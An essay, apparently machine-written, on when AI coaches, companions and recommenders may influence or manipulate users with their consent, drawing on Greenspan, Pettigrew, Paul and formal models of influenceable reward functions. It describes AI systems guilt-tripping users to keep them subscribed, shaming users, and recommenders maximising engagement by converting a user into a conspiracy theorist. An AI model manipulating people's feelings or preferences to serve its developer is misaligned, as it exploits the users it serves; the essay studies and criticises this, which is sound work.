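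Dana can learn afterwards what she can't know beforehand. Greenspan discusses a test from the philosopher Annette Baier: trust is appropriate if it would survive learning what the other party was relying on, even if one couldn't have known this at the time. The coach could show Dana the true distances every Sunday and mark the ones it changed. She may laugh or feel cheated. Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, writes that a justified sense of betrayal afterwards is often the distinguishing mark of manipulation. If Dana feels betrayed in the first week, she can still do something about it.

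Greenspan thinks Baier's test misses some cases. Her counterexample is an academic known for high standards, whose colleagues put her in charge of a tenure decision to avoid criticising the candidate openly. The academic may know their plan, value her own high standards and agree about the candidate, and still resent being used. Dana may be proud of her competitive streak and not mind a coach that plays on it, but she could still object on learning that the coach had her race an invented rival along a route past a sponsor's shop. So the Sunday review should cover whose purpose each trick served.

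### Ulysses arrangements

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a Ulysses arrangement, a person authorises others in advance to overrule what they later say they want. Dana might say, "When I tell you at six in the morning to leave me alone, don't do it."

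Normally a person's latest answer counts, and someone who has changed her mind about an operation doesn't have to prove that her second thoughts are better than her first. Dana's permission on Sunday doesn't override her refusal on Tuesday merely because it came first. Its authority comes from her having predicted both the refusal and its cause. If she said that sleepiness would make her refuse, and it now does, the coach respects her considered judgement by persisting. The friend who manipulated a woman into staying away from an abusive partner was protecting the woman's decision uninvited, and would have had a much better justification if the woman had said weeks before, "If I start to go back, use anything that works."

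The later refusal should take priority when it rests on something the earlier self didn't foresee. Dana planned for rain and laziness, but not for a sprained ankle or her father's death. It should also take priority when it outlasts the weakness she predicted. If at noon, after coffee, she still wants the messages to stop, she has changed her mind. Finally, it should take priority when overriding it could do serious, irreversible harm.

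The coach should also stop when it is unsure whether Dana has withdrawn her permission. She loses little by missing a run, but shaming her after she has really withdrawn permission is as wrong as if she had never given it. Since a program can't reliably tell a sleepy "leave me alone" from a desperate one, Dana could agree in advance that ordinary grumbling doesn't count. She could then choose a phrase she is unlikely to type by accident, such as "cancel the shame agreement", to end the arrangement at once, for any reason.

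It also matters who gets the power to hold you to your decision. Greenspan imagines a disloyal crew that uses Ulysses's helplessness to stage a mutiny. Ulysses put himself in their power voluntarily, but they still violate his autonomy because he gave them that power for a different purpose. Suppose Carla tells her AI companion not to let her cancel her subscription when she's in a bad mood. In the myth, the crew also wanted to avoid a shipwreck, but the companion's developer earns money every month that Carla stays. If she wants someone to hold her to a decision about the subscription, she should ask a friend.

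Ulysses also relied on rope rather than trickery. Ana could ask her streaming service at eight o'clock to lock itself at eleven, which would openly remove an option without manipulating her feelings. When a lock is enough, there is no need to permit manipulation. Dana has no practical way to lock away her sofa, which is why she is tempted to use shame.

### Pettigrew on how preferences form

Ashton and Franklin notice a loophole in their own proposal. A recommender that followed its users' preferences about their preferences could change those too, and then change everything else with permission. They think this might be hard because such preferences are comparatively stable. A nearby burger bar, for example, can change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. But they leave the question open. If a system did this, a user could meet every condition above and give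 her permission sincerely, and we might still hesitate to rely on that permission.

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew on the Blog of the APA, explains a similar hesitation. Suppose you offer a visitor an ornament from your shelf. You sincerely want the visitor to have it, but you became so generous because your family punished you whenever you wanted anything for yourself. Or suppose you agree to risky surgery because your teachers, television and everyone around you have taught you that only a productive life has value. In both cases, Pettigrew thinks, your consent seems less than fully effective. The visitor who takes the ornament does something wrong, though less wrong than if you hadn't offered it.

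Philosophers often call such preferences adaptive, because people form them by adjusting to pressure or to a lack of options. Pettigrew focuses on how these preferences form. Their content isn't the problem, since generosity formed in another way can be admirable, and outside influence alone can't be, since it helps shape nearly all our preferences. He argues that even strong, unjust pressure can produce preferences that serve as a basis for consent.

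The main example is Holt, who never wanted children. Society penalises childless people, Holt's partner adds to the pressure, and Holt gives in. Raising the child forces Holt to pay close attention to what parenting involves. Holt once thought imaginative play dull and repetitive, but comes to see it as a way of forming a bond. Pettigrew compares this with a case from Iris Murdoch, in which a woman thinks her daughter-in-law vulgar, then reflects on her more carefully and comes to find her "refreshingly simple". If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective.

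For Pettigrew, the difference is how much room a mechanism leaves for free agency. Fear of punishment leaves you little room to decide whether to have the preference. An environment with too little information may leave you that room, but it deprives you of what you need to use it, such as other ways of thinking. Being forced into contact with something is also unjust, but you can still make up your own mind about it.

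This account is persuasive for the ornament and the surgery. It is less secure for Holt's case, because a parent who can't undo parenthood has a strong motive to find it worthwhile. Pettigrew lists rationalising a past choice separately from attention as a way of forming preferences, but the two may feel the same to the person doing it.

Pettigrew's essay is about unjust social pressure and doesn't discuss AI, so the example here extends its argument to a new case. After six months with her companion, Carla renews her subscription for a year, and she sincerely wants to. If she has noticed that describing her day helps her understand it, then attention has shaped her preference, and the renewal is fairly well justified. But she may have come to want the conversations because wanting them spares her the guilt of leaving, after months of hearing how lonely the companion would be without her.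 That resembles the ornament case in a milder form. Or the companion may have become the only one she talks to about her life, and may keep suggesting that her sister doesn't understand her, which would be closer to the surgery case. Probably all three influences are present to some degree.

Even in the worse cases, Carla's renewal isn't void, and the company doesn't steal her money by accepting it. But the company can't cite the renewal as proof that she approves of how it kept her as a customer. The same is true if her renewal is sound. Her agreement to next year doesn't excuse last year's guilt trips, just as Holt's agreement to a second child doesn't excuse the pressure to have the first.

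There is also more reason to distrust attention here than in Holt's nursery, because nobody designed the child to hold anyone's attention, whereas a developer may choose a companion's replies partly because they keep people talking. When an interested party directs your attention, the effect can be similar to having too little information. Carla's preference would be better supported if she also considered things the companion gives her no reason to look at, such as how many hours she spends with it and who she has stopped phoning.

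### Implied permission and terms of service

Much permission between people is unspoken. Greenspan thinks some roles carry a licence to manipulate, because we set up those relationships to work partly by means other than reasoned argument. A teacher who feigns enthusiasm and a friend who cheers us up both have this licence. It covers only the role, and Greenspan compares going beyond it to price-fixing, because one party has rigged the terms of the exchange.

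By choosing something called a coach, Ben probably accepts some pep talk, including encouragement the program has no evidence for, such as "You've got this." He probably doesn't accept shaming, because human coaches differ too much on it for there to be a settled understanding. There is hardly any settled understanding for AI companions, and calling a product a friend doesn't give the company the permission people give their friends.

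Unspoken terms are especially suspicious when one party works to keep them unspoken. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, since the alternative was something worse. In a variation a student reported, employees also had to talk as if they had volunteered. They may see exactly what is going on, but they can't easily raise it. Carla can try asking the companion why it said it would be lonely. If she gets a straight answer, the terms are at least open to discussion, but if the companion acts hurt, they aren't.

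Companies may prefer to rely on the terms of service, which the user expressly accepted. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, explain that this sort of acceptance lacks what consent in medicine or research normally has: a specific purpose, a clear scope, identifiable people responsible, limits in time and a real way to withdraw. They write mainly about personal data. For example, a voice actor who agrees to record for audiobooks can't foresee all the speech that a model trained on the recordings might later generate in the same voice, and the original agreement means less and less as the model changes.

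Both problems carry over to influence. A clause such as "we may personalise your experience" doesn't mention tactics such as shame, so even someone who reads every word won't learn how the system will influence them. The system also keeps changing. Meta released eight versions of its AI characters in the period that Nie and colleagues describe, and a user who accepted the first had no way to assess the tactics of the last.

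A company might reply that it is users' own fault if they don't find out more. Hyams observes that we tend to hold people to their consent when their ignorance is their own fault, but not when the other side deliberately withheld information. A developer deliberately withholds information if it tests several shaming messages, keeps the most effective one and tells users only about "smart reminders".

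### Children and people in crisis

How competent someone must be to consent depends on what she is agreeing to. In Hyams's example, a little girl can consent to buy a chocolate mouse. Her consent to surgery may need her parents' consent as well, and her consent to sex may be ineffective even if they consent too. Similarly, a twelve-year-old can probably let a spelling app tease her about missed practice. A coaching app that shames her needs a parent's consent too, and the parent should read the messages. Neither she nor her parent should be able to authorize a companion app that exploits her loneliness to keep her talking.

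A crisis can take away an adult's normal capacity to consent. Hyams thinks that someone coming round from an anaesthetic can't give effective consent to most things, even if she chose to have the operation for cosmetic reasons. So it makes no difference whether a person brought the impairment on herself. If someone who is very drunk or in despair tells a chatbot to be as cruel as it likes, the chatbot shouldn't treat this as permission. Permission given earlier should also lapse in a crisis that the person didn't anticipate when she gave it. If Dana becomes severely depressed in February, the coach should stop shaming her, even if she is too low to type the phrase.

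While they are well, people can plan how they want to be treated in a crisis. Someone with recurring depression might write, "If I say I'm worthless, don't argue with me. Remind me to ring my brother, and keep reminding me." A man in the early stages of dementia might tell his daughter which songs to play if he becomes frightened at night, and whether he minds her changing the subject when he asks for his dead wife. These are gentle Ulysses arrangements, and they give family and others who help better guidance than a guess.

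### A sample permission

Dana can put all this on one page. For the reviewing, she can borrow from *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework for organisations. Its measures include logging interactions that carry a risk of manipulation, telling users when the system means an output to influence them, and collecting and reviewing complaints. The framework leaves these jobs to the organisation, but Dana wants a reviewer with no stake in how often she opens the app, so she picks her sister Ruth, who doesn't run and has known her all her life. She makes the permission expire after four weeks and plans to spend a week without the messages before deciding on another four, so that she doesn't renew it while they are still influencing her.

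| Part | What Dana writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To run three times a week, so that I'm fit for the half-marathon on 18 April 2027. If I'm ill or injured, resting serves this purpose and running doesn't. |
| Allowed means | If I miss a planned run, you may send up to two messages that day meant to make me feel ashamed of missing it. During a run, you may understate the distance left by up to a tenth. Keep going if I only grumble. |
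| Forbidden means | Nothing about my weight, my looks, my family or my work. No claims that you are hurt or disappointed. No messages that other people can see. No shame to sell me anything or to keep me subscribed. No new methods unless I agree to them first. |
| End date | This runs from 4 to 31 January 2027 and doesn't renew itself. It ends at once, without discussion, if I type "cancel the shame agreement". |
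| Outside reviewer | Every Sunday, send my sister Ruth and me all the shaming messages and the true distances. Ruth may end this at any time and doesn't have to give a reason. |

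## Judging benefit when the preferences themselves have changed

Dana's permission expires on 31 January, and she will then have to decide whether four weeks of shaming did her good. If she has come to love running, she will probably say yes. In December, when she didn't care for running, she might have said that a new hobby wasn't worth a month of feeling ashamed. Both answers would be sincere, and she couldn't choose between them by checking her training log.

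The same difficulty arises for anyone who defends manipulation by its benefits, since a system can make people satisfied by changing what satisfies them.

### Reading and clips

Omar used to spend his evenings reading novels. A year ago he installed an app that plays short clips, and his taste has gradually changed. Suppose he scores evenings from 0 (the worst he can imagine) to 10 (the best). Reading scores 8 and clips score 3 by his old preferences, but reading scores 4 and clips score 7 by his new ones. A score of 8 for reading means he would be indifferent between a guaranteed evening of reading and an 80% chance of the best evening with a 20% chance of the worst.

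We can combine the two sets of scores by giving the old preferences a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the new ones the rest:

$$\text{reading} = 8w + 4(1-w) = 4 + 4w$$

$$\text{clips} = 3w + 7(1-w) = 7 - 4w$$

Reading is better whenever 4 + 4*w* exceeds 7 − 4*w*, which happens when *w* is above 3/8, or 0.375.

| Weight on old preferences | Reading | Clips | What the weight assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
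| 1 | 8 | 3 | Only the preferences Omar had before the app count |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | Both sets count equally, however he came by them |
| 0.375 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Break-even |
| 0.25 | 5 | 6 | The Omar who will live through the evenings counts three times as much |
| 0 | 4 | 7 | Only his present preferences count |

The break-even weight depends on how strong each preference is. Omar used to prefer reading by 5 points and now prefers clips by 3, so the break-even weight is 3/(5 + 3), or 0.375. If the app had changed him more, so that he now gave clips 10 and reading 1, it would be 9/14, or about 0.64. So if we fix the weight at one half, the mild change of taste counts against the app and the drastic one counts in its favour, which is worrying in a rule for judging manipulation.

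The sum also treats a point as worth the same to Omar before and after the change. The gambles can't establish this, because they only place each evening between the best and the worst he could imagine at the time.

### Trusting the earlier or the later self

The app hadn't influenced the earlier Omar yet, which is an obvious reason to trust his preferences. But if we always judged benefit by earlier preferences, nobody could benefit from acquiring a taste. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) recalls telling his brother, who loathed broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother objected that he would then end up eating something he hated.

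The joke works because the brother would enjoy the broccoli by then. He has always wanted food that tastes good to him, and only the source of the pleasure would change. Omar's case is similar if he has only ever wanted a pleasant evening. In that case, we should compare the 8 he used to get from reading with the 7 he now gets from clips, and the app has left him slightly worse off, although he sincerely prefers clips to books.

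That comparison scores each evening by the preferences Omar has that evening. Pettigrew objects that, as a general rule, this makes it too easy to justify changing someone. In one of his examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values fairly well, or a police officer. Police work would frustrate her at first, but it would probably teach her to value conformity, and would then suit her very slightly better than conservation work suits her now. Under the rule, she should join the police however much she would have to change. Pettigrew thinks this gives too little weight to her present values.

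Perhaps we should trust the later self, who has tried both ways of living. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if the people it steers would afterwards judge themselves better off. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) takes this to mean the judgement they would make with all the evidence, plenty of time and no errors of reasoning.

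Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul have since raised a problem with this test. Suppose a government nudges a happily childless man into adopting. He bonds with the child and is now glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes. Like Tarsney's standard, the test has the man judge with better information, but still by his new preferences.

Elizabeth Harman calls the first-person version of this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. It seems fine when someone uses it to motivate themselves to go for a run, but it goes badly wrong in a case Pettigrew adapts from Harman. Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she conceives now, she will love that particular child and be glad she didn't wait, since a later child would have been a different person, but this future gladness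 is a poor reason not to wait.

Asking people both before and after isn't enough to judge whether they benefited. Pettigrew imagines someone who, before deciding, values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both times, but adopting leaves him with a life he values at 12 instead of one he would have continued to value at 120. Similarly, Carla could prefer her companion to her friends both when she starts using it and a year later, even if by then she enjoys both much less.

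Pettigrew argues that such tests compare the wrong things. In them, the changed person compares the life they got with the life they missed. For Omar, that means comparing 7 for clips with 4 for reading. The useful comparison is between the 7 he gives clips now that he watches them and the 8 he would have given reading if he had gone on reading.

### Trusting higher-order preferences or an objective standard

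Omar might settle the matter himself if he has a view about which tastes to have. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness and dislikes frivolity, but would like to be a little less serious. If he spends time with a more playful friend, his preferences will move in the direction he wants, which seems a good reason to welcome the change. Similarly, if Omar would like to love novels again, that seems a good reason to put the phone away.

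Higher-order preferences need careful interpretation, though. Ashton and Franklin describe a guilty pleasure as something a person likes but dislikes liking, and point out that the person may still not want to stop liking it. They distinguish this from a wish about one's future preferences, such as one author's wish to start liking mushrooms. A recommender can frustrate that kind of wish without changing the person, by never offering mushrooms.

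Pettigrew has two objections to letting higher-order preferences decide every case. First, they may change along with the tastes they are about, so that Omar ends up loving clips and being happy that he does. Second, there is no general reason why they should prevail when the two conflict. Someone who watches reality television and wishes he preferred Handel could learn to love Handel, but he could also decide that the wish was snobbery and drop it. Franklin and colleagues similarly warn that a weak preference about one's preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

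The remaining way to avoid choosing between Omar's two sets of preferences is to say that one of them is right. Perhaps an evening with a good novel is better than an evening of clips, whichever Omar prefers. On this view, a change in what we value is a change of opinion about what is valuable, so we can ask whether Omar's judgment improved or got worse.

This explains well why some later opinions deserve no deference. A person who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes he will be confident he is floating in outer space, but that gives him no reason to believe it now. If the app works on Omar more like a drug than an education, he needn't defer to the opinion it will leave him with.

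But Pettigrew rejects the view that there is one correct set of values as extreme and implausible. Even if it were true, Tarsney's objection to AI paternalism would apply, because developers or regulators would end up deciding which values are correct. An objective standard is most convincing where hardly anyone disagrees, as when a change of taste ruins someone's sleep or leaves them without friends. It is much less convincing when the change is only in which novels or clips someone likes.

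### A weighted combination

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides, rather as a chief executive decides for a company. The value of a possible life history *h* is a weighted average of how much each self in that history values it:

$$U(h) = \sum_i \alpha_i(h)\, U_i(h)$$

Here *U*ᵢ(*h*) is the value self *i* gives to the whole history *h*, and αᵢ(*h*) is the weight the present self gives to self *i*. Since nobody knows which history will follow from a choice, the present self averages over the possible histories, using its present beliefs about how likely each is.

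How much weight each self gets is partly up to the person. Pettigrew thinks we are normally obliged to give every self some weight, unless its values are morally abhorrent. We may owe more to a past self whose sacrifices we benefit from, and to the future selves whom the choice will affect most. Beyond that, we are free to favour selves we feel close to, through shared memories or shared values, or to treat them all alike.

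Only the selves that exist in a history judge it. Suppose Omar is deciding whether to install the app and knows what it will do to him. If he stays with reading, the Omar who loves clips never exists to give reading a 4, so reading scores 8 whatever the weights. Clips score 7 − 4*w*, which is never more than 7, so he should refuse the app at every weight.

A year later, Omar loves clips whether he keeps the app or not. If his old taste won't return, the earlier calculation applies, and reading is the better choice only if *w* is above 0.375. So it can be reasonable for Omar to keep an app that it was unreasonable for him to install. A developer who gets him to install the app makes it easier to get him to keep it.

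Pettigrew's numbers for the man who grows to love being a parent show a weakness in the method. Before adopting, the man values parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12. Afterwards he would value parenthood at 128. With three-quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood scores

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 8 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 128 = 38$$

against 12 for staying childless. After he adopts, his present self favours parenthood too, so by Pettigrew's revised test a government may nudge him into it. With these weights, any later score above 24 would have been enough. A manipulator who can produce a sufficiently intense attachment can therefore meet the test, and none of the considerations Pettigrew gives for setting the weights asks how the later self came to be so attached.

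Pettigrew deals separately with part of this worry, the case of people who haven't decided how much weight to give their future selves. He thinks it wrong for a government to use that indecision to shape their ends in a way they wouldn't have chosen, for the same reason that party propaganda in schools would be wrong. The danger is the power of whoever does the shaping, so he extends the point to any actor with very significant power over a person's life. A company whose app fills most of Omar's evenings might well qualify. Most people have never thought about these weights, so this restriction could protect them more than the sum does.

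### Changes that nobody can value beforehand

All these calculations assume that people can estimate how much they will value something after it has changed them. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, Paul disputes this assumption for the choice to have a child. People usually make that choice by trying to imagine what being a parent would be like for them. Paul argues that they can't know this before they have a child, so choosing this way isn't rational, whether or not they decide to become parents.

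An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way, and personally transformative if it radically alters your core preferences or priorities. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives tasting durian for the first time as an example of the first kind. Becoming a parent is both. A personal transformation needn't be for the better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war leaves some people kinder and others more callous.

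One reply is to treat your own future enjoyment as one more uncertain fact and ask people who already know. In Pettigrew's simplified example, 10% of parents value the experience at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. A person with no other evidence can use those shares as probabilities:

$$0.1\times 10 + 0.6\times 3 + 0.3\times(-12) = -0.8$$

If staying childless is worth 0 to them, they should narrowly decide against it, without ever having imagined what parenthood is like.

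Paul finds such a decision inauthentic because it replaces a person's own perspective with statistics about others. Pettigrew answers that the statistics are evidence about the person's own future values, so using them isn't like letting the majority settle a moral question. Sarah Moss objects to using the statistics because she thinks a probability can justify a choice only if it amounts to knowledge, and figures for all parents don't rule out that parents like you are quite different. *Expecting the Unexpected* is more encouraging. It argues that new experiences resemble familiar ones, and that partial knowledge of what something is like is often enough to estimate its value.

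That last reply works well for Omar. He knows from one evening what watching clips is like, and he has probably lost whole weekends to some trivial pastime before. It works less well for Carla if her companion is the first machine she has confided in. She could ask people who have used one for years, but Paul's vampire example shows why this may not help. In it, your friends have become vampires and warmly recommend it, but they now have the preferences of vampires. Carla would learn more from people who stopped using a companion, and from facts such as how often long-term users see their friends.

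Paul suggests that we can still choose a transformative experience rationally if we want to discover who we will become. Carla could have that curiosity, and it would justify her in trying a companion, but not the company in choosing who she becomes.

### A model that includes the person's preferences

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, turn the problem into mathematics. Engineers commonly model a learning system as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system takes an action, the action makes various next states more or less likely, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add the person's frame of mind, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, to the things an action can change:

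$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

This is the probability of the next state and the next frame of mind, given the present ones and the system's action *a*. Each frame of mind θ has its own reward function, so the same event can have several scores. An evening of clips on the app scores 3 if Omar still has his old preferences and 7 if he has the new ones, and watching the clips makes the new ones more likely. If different reward functions rank different policies (rules for choosing actions) highest, the model alone doesn't determine which policy is best.

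Their main example is Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. Bob never wants to see this content before he is converted, but always wants to afterwards. Suppose the system scores each moment by the preferences Bob has then and maximises the total, which is roughly what recommenders do when they maximise engagement over time. Showing the content scores −100 the first time and +100 each time after that, so after three rounds the total is 100 and still rising. By this standard, the best policy is to convert Bob and keep him converted.

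Scoring everything by Bob's final preferences is worse, because converting him is then the best policy even over a single round. Carroll and colleagues compare this with training chatbots on people's approval, where a reply can influence the person who judges it.

Judging outcomes by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the system meets him before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one, the system will keep him one, and will pull him back if he starts to recover. A therapy chatbot that served a patient's initial preferences could also encourage unhealthy habits of thought that the patient was about to question. Acting on initial preferences can even lead to their replacement. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, which he will then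 dislike.

Making the system plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably help. This removes the incentive to change people's preferences slowly, but the system will still serve clickbait, which pleases people now and erodes their trust later. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use.

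They also notice that changing the story can reverse our judgement while the mathematics stays the same. We can see this with Omar's numbers. A boy might give clips 8 and reading 3, then 4 and 7 after a year with a patient librarian. If we put more than 0.375 of the weight on his old preferences, the librarian made his evenings worse, yet most of us think she did him good. We must be relying on something the scores leave out, such as how she changed him or what reading is worth.

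### At least as good as doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious test that avoids choosing among preferences. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if, by every reward function the person could come to have, it is at least as good as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

*EU*_θ is a policy's expected total score when everything that happens is judged by the standards of the frame of mind θ. π_noop is the policy of doing nothing, and Θ is the set of frames of mind the system could bring about.

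Inaction always passes, because putting π_noop on both sides gives two equal numbers. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead explains this result by saying that inaction leaves preferences unchanged. The result doesn't require that assumption, which may not hold in this model because people's preferences can change without the system's influence.

Few policies other than inaction may be able to pass. Suppose Omar will read all evening if the system does nothing. Filling his evening with clips instead raises its score from 4 to 7 by his new preferences but lowers it from 8 to 3 by his old ones, so that policy fails. An evening of reading with ten minutes of clips at the end would pass if it scored 8 by his old preferences and 5 by his new ones. But if those ten minutes lowered the score by his old preferences even to 7.9, it would fail. In Bob's case, inaction is the only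 policy that passes.

The test is so strict because a system must pass by the standards of every possible frame of mind, including those the person never reaches. Suppose a tutoring program could make a pupil hate mathematics by teaching badly, but it teaches well and she enjoys the subject. Θ still includes the state in which she hates mathematics, and by the reward function she would have in that state, no lessons would have been better, so the good lessons fail. The more ways a system could change people, the more reward functions it has to satisfy, even if it never makes those changes.

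When several policies pass the test, Carroll and colleagues choose one that no alternative beats on one reward function without doing worse on another. When only inaction passes, they suggest reconsidering whether to build the system at all. That advice is sensible for a system that turns people into conspiracy theorists but excessive for the tutoring program. It is better to use the test to find changes that need no further defence than to require every change to pass it.

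### Five limits on changing people

Kanwal and Tran think influence on preferences is unavoidable, so they look for limits on it. They describe preferences as having four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, a sense of who one is, and general values. They think a system should do what it estimates is best for the person's well-being, within five limits.

*Inner coherence* limits conflict between the layers. Let *D*_coh measure how far they pull in different directions at time *t*, given the person's situation *s*. The total over the whole period must stay within a tolerance:

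$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$$

The factor γ, which is at most 1, lets distant conflicts count for less. For several months, Omar wants another clip at ten o'clock but still thinks of himself as a reader, so the total conflict grows until he stops thinking of himself that way. A fast conversion may therefore produce less conflict than a slow one, so this limit gives little protection against fast conversions.

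*Reflective endorsement* requires that the person doesn't reject what happened when looking back:

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here τ is the whole course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the end of it. *D*_refl is high if, at that point, the person would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. This measure detects changes that people come to regret, but it relies on their later preferences.

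*Bounded influence* limits how far preferences move from a baseline policy π₀, which stands for how they would otherwise have developed. The gap at time *t* is the distance *d* between the person's expected preferences under the two policies. There is a budget *B* for the total and a cap δ_max on each step:

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

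$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{for all } t$$

Omar's year shows how someone can pass the endorsement test but break this limit. We can summarise his preferences by how much more he values reading than clips, which was 8 − 3 = 5 before the app and is 4 − 7 = −3 now. Suppose this difference would have stayed at 5 without the app, the budget is 10 and the cap is 3.

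| Months with the app | Reading's lead | Lead without the app | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| 9 | −1 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | −3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |

At the end of the year, Omar rates his evenings of clips 7 and the reading he missed 4. He wouldn't change anything, so *D*_refl is 0 and he passes the endorsement test at any tolerance. But the gap exceeded the cap at six months, and the total exceeded the budget at nine months.

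Kanwal and Tran present the cap as a limit on how fast people change, but their formula limits how far people are from the baseline at each moment. This protects better against slow change. Omar's lead fell by only 2 points a quarter, so a cap of 3 points on each quarter's movement would never have stopped the app.

The formula also has a flaw, because it compares expected preferences, which are averages over possible outcomes. Suppose an app were equally likely to erase reading's lead of 5 or double it to 10. The average lead would still be 5, so the measured difference would be zero, even though Omar's preferences would be certain to change a great deal. Anyone using the limit should compare the whole spread of outcomes.

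*Epistemic integrity* covers factual beliefs that feed into preferences. On average, the error in each of them must not grow:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}(b_{t+1})\big] \le \mathcal{E}(b_t)$$

Here *b* is such a belief and ℰ measures its error against the evidence. Kanwal and Tran report from their earlier research that students' preferences about education can rest on mistaken theories of learning, and that these preferences change when someone corrects the theories. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements. If the app leads Omar to believe, wrongly, that he can no longer follow a novel, it breaks this limit. If he has come to like clips only because he has seen so many, he may have no false belief to correct.

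*Empowerment under uncertainty* is the one limit they state only in words. When a system's estimate of what someone wants is uncertain, conflicted or unstable, it should keep the person's options open and avoid committing the person to a guess. Those options include what the person is mentally able to do. If Omar really has lost the ability to concentrate on a novel, he has fewer ways to spend an evening, even though his books are still on the shelf.

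### Who picks the baseline

The verdict on Omar's app depends on assuming that his love of reading would have lasted. If we instead compare the app with a rival that would have brought reading's lead down to −2, the gap at the end of the year is only 1, whereas the gap is 3 if we compare it with an app that plays clips at random and leaves the lead at 0. So an app can look harmless because its competitors are just as bad.

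Researchers have not agreed on a baseline. Carroll and colleagues use inaction, but concede that it can be hard to define in practice. For a feed, inaction could mean an empty screen, posts in chronological order, or no feed at all. An earlier proposal used random recommendations, which Ashton and Franklin consider a merely pragmatic choice. They also object that measuring distance from any baseline doesn't show whether the user welcomes the change.

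Kanwal and Tran don't specify a baseline but suggest that it should suit the setting. A tutoring program might be compared with a human tutor, and by that standard the boy's librarian has moved him no further than she should. They add that no intervention is the wrong baseline for a person already on a harmful path. If a man's drinking is getting steadily worse, a program that helps him stop will move him further from that baseline every month, and a strict budget would require the program to limit its help.

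Whoever picks the baseline can therefore decide the result. The developer has the best data but also the most to gain from a lenient choice. Omar is a doubtful judge after a year of clips. He may sincerely say that people his age are tired after work and that he would have given up novels anyway. A regulator could set one baseline for a whole class of products, but that baseline would fit some users badly. A parent choosing for a twelve-year-old has to consider that the child's tastes would have changed a good deal in a year without any app.

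The most trustworthy baseline is one that the user, or somebody with no stake in the product, chose before the system had much effect. The developer's data can show how similar people fared without the system. Omar never recorded how he hoped his tastes would develop, but Dana said what change she wanted when she gave permission. If she loves running in February, that is close to what she asked for. If she runs only on days when the app is tracking her, it has changed her in a way she didn't ask for, even if she says she is happy with it.

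## Limits that hold whatever the user agrees to

Dana chose to rule out remarks about her weight and to end her permission on a fixed date, but she could have set neither limit. Even if she had written "do whatever it takes, for as long as it takes" and meant it, some limits should still bind the developer.

### Why permission isn't always enough

A user can release the developer only from duties it owes to that user. Suppose a lorry driver asks an app to keep him driving by playing on his fear of failure whenever he wants to stop for the night. He may accept the risk of driving exhausted, but other people on the road haven't, so his consent doesn't release the developer from its duties to them.

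Vulnerable users need fixed limits because a company can't examine its users one at a time, the way a surgeon talks to each patient before operating. A companion app with a million users shows them all the same settings page, including people in a crisis and children who lied about their age. These vulnerable users' permission may be invalid, and the developer often can't tell. If a method would seriously harm them, it may be better to withhold it from everyone than to offer it to anyone who ticks a consent box.

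Permission also depends on being able to withdraw it. John Stuart Mill argued that nobody can validly sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give up all later use of it. Software can produce a milder version of this without locking the user in. Suppose Carla told her AI companion to make sure she never wanted to leave. A year later she could still cancel, but she might not want to, and she might have no friends left to suggest it.

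### The charge of paternalism

These limits will sound paternalistic to many people. Adults may smoke, box and take vows of obedience, even though all three can harm them and the vows are meant to be hard to undo. If Carla is housebound and would rather have a devoted companion than a social life she can't get, it seems arrogant for a regulator to refuse her.

The charge doesn't apply to limits that protect other people. It is weaker against a limit that protects the power to withdraw, since this keeps Carla's later choices open without telling her which to make. These limits bind sellers, so nobody would punish Carla for wanting the companion, and she could still ask a friend to talk her out of leaving.

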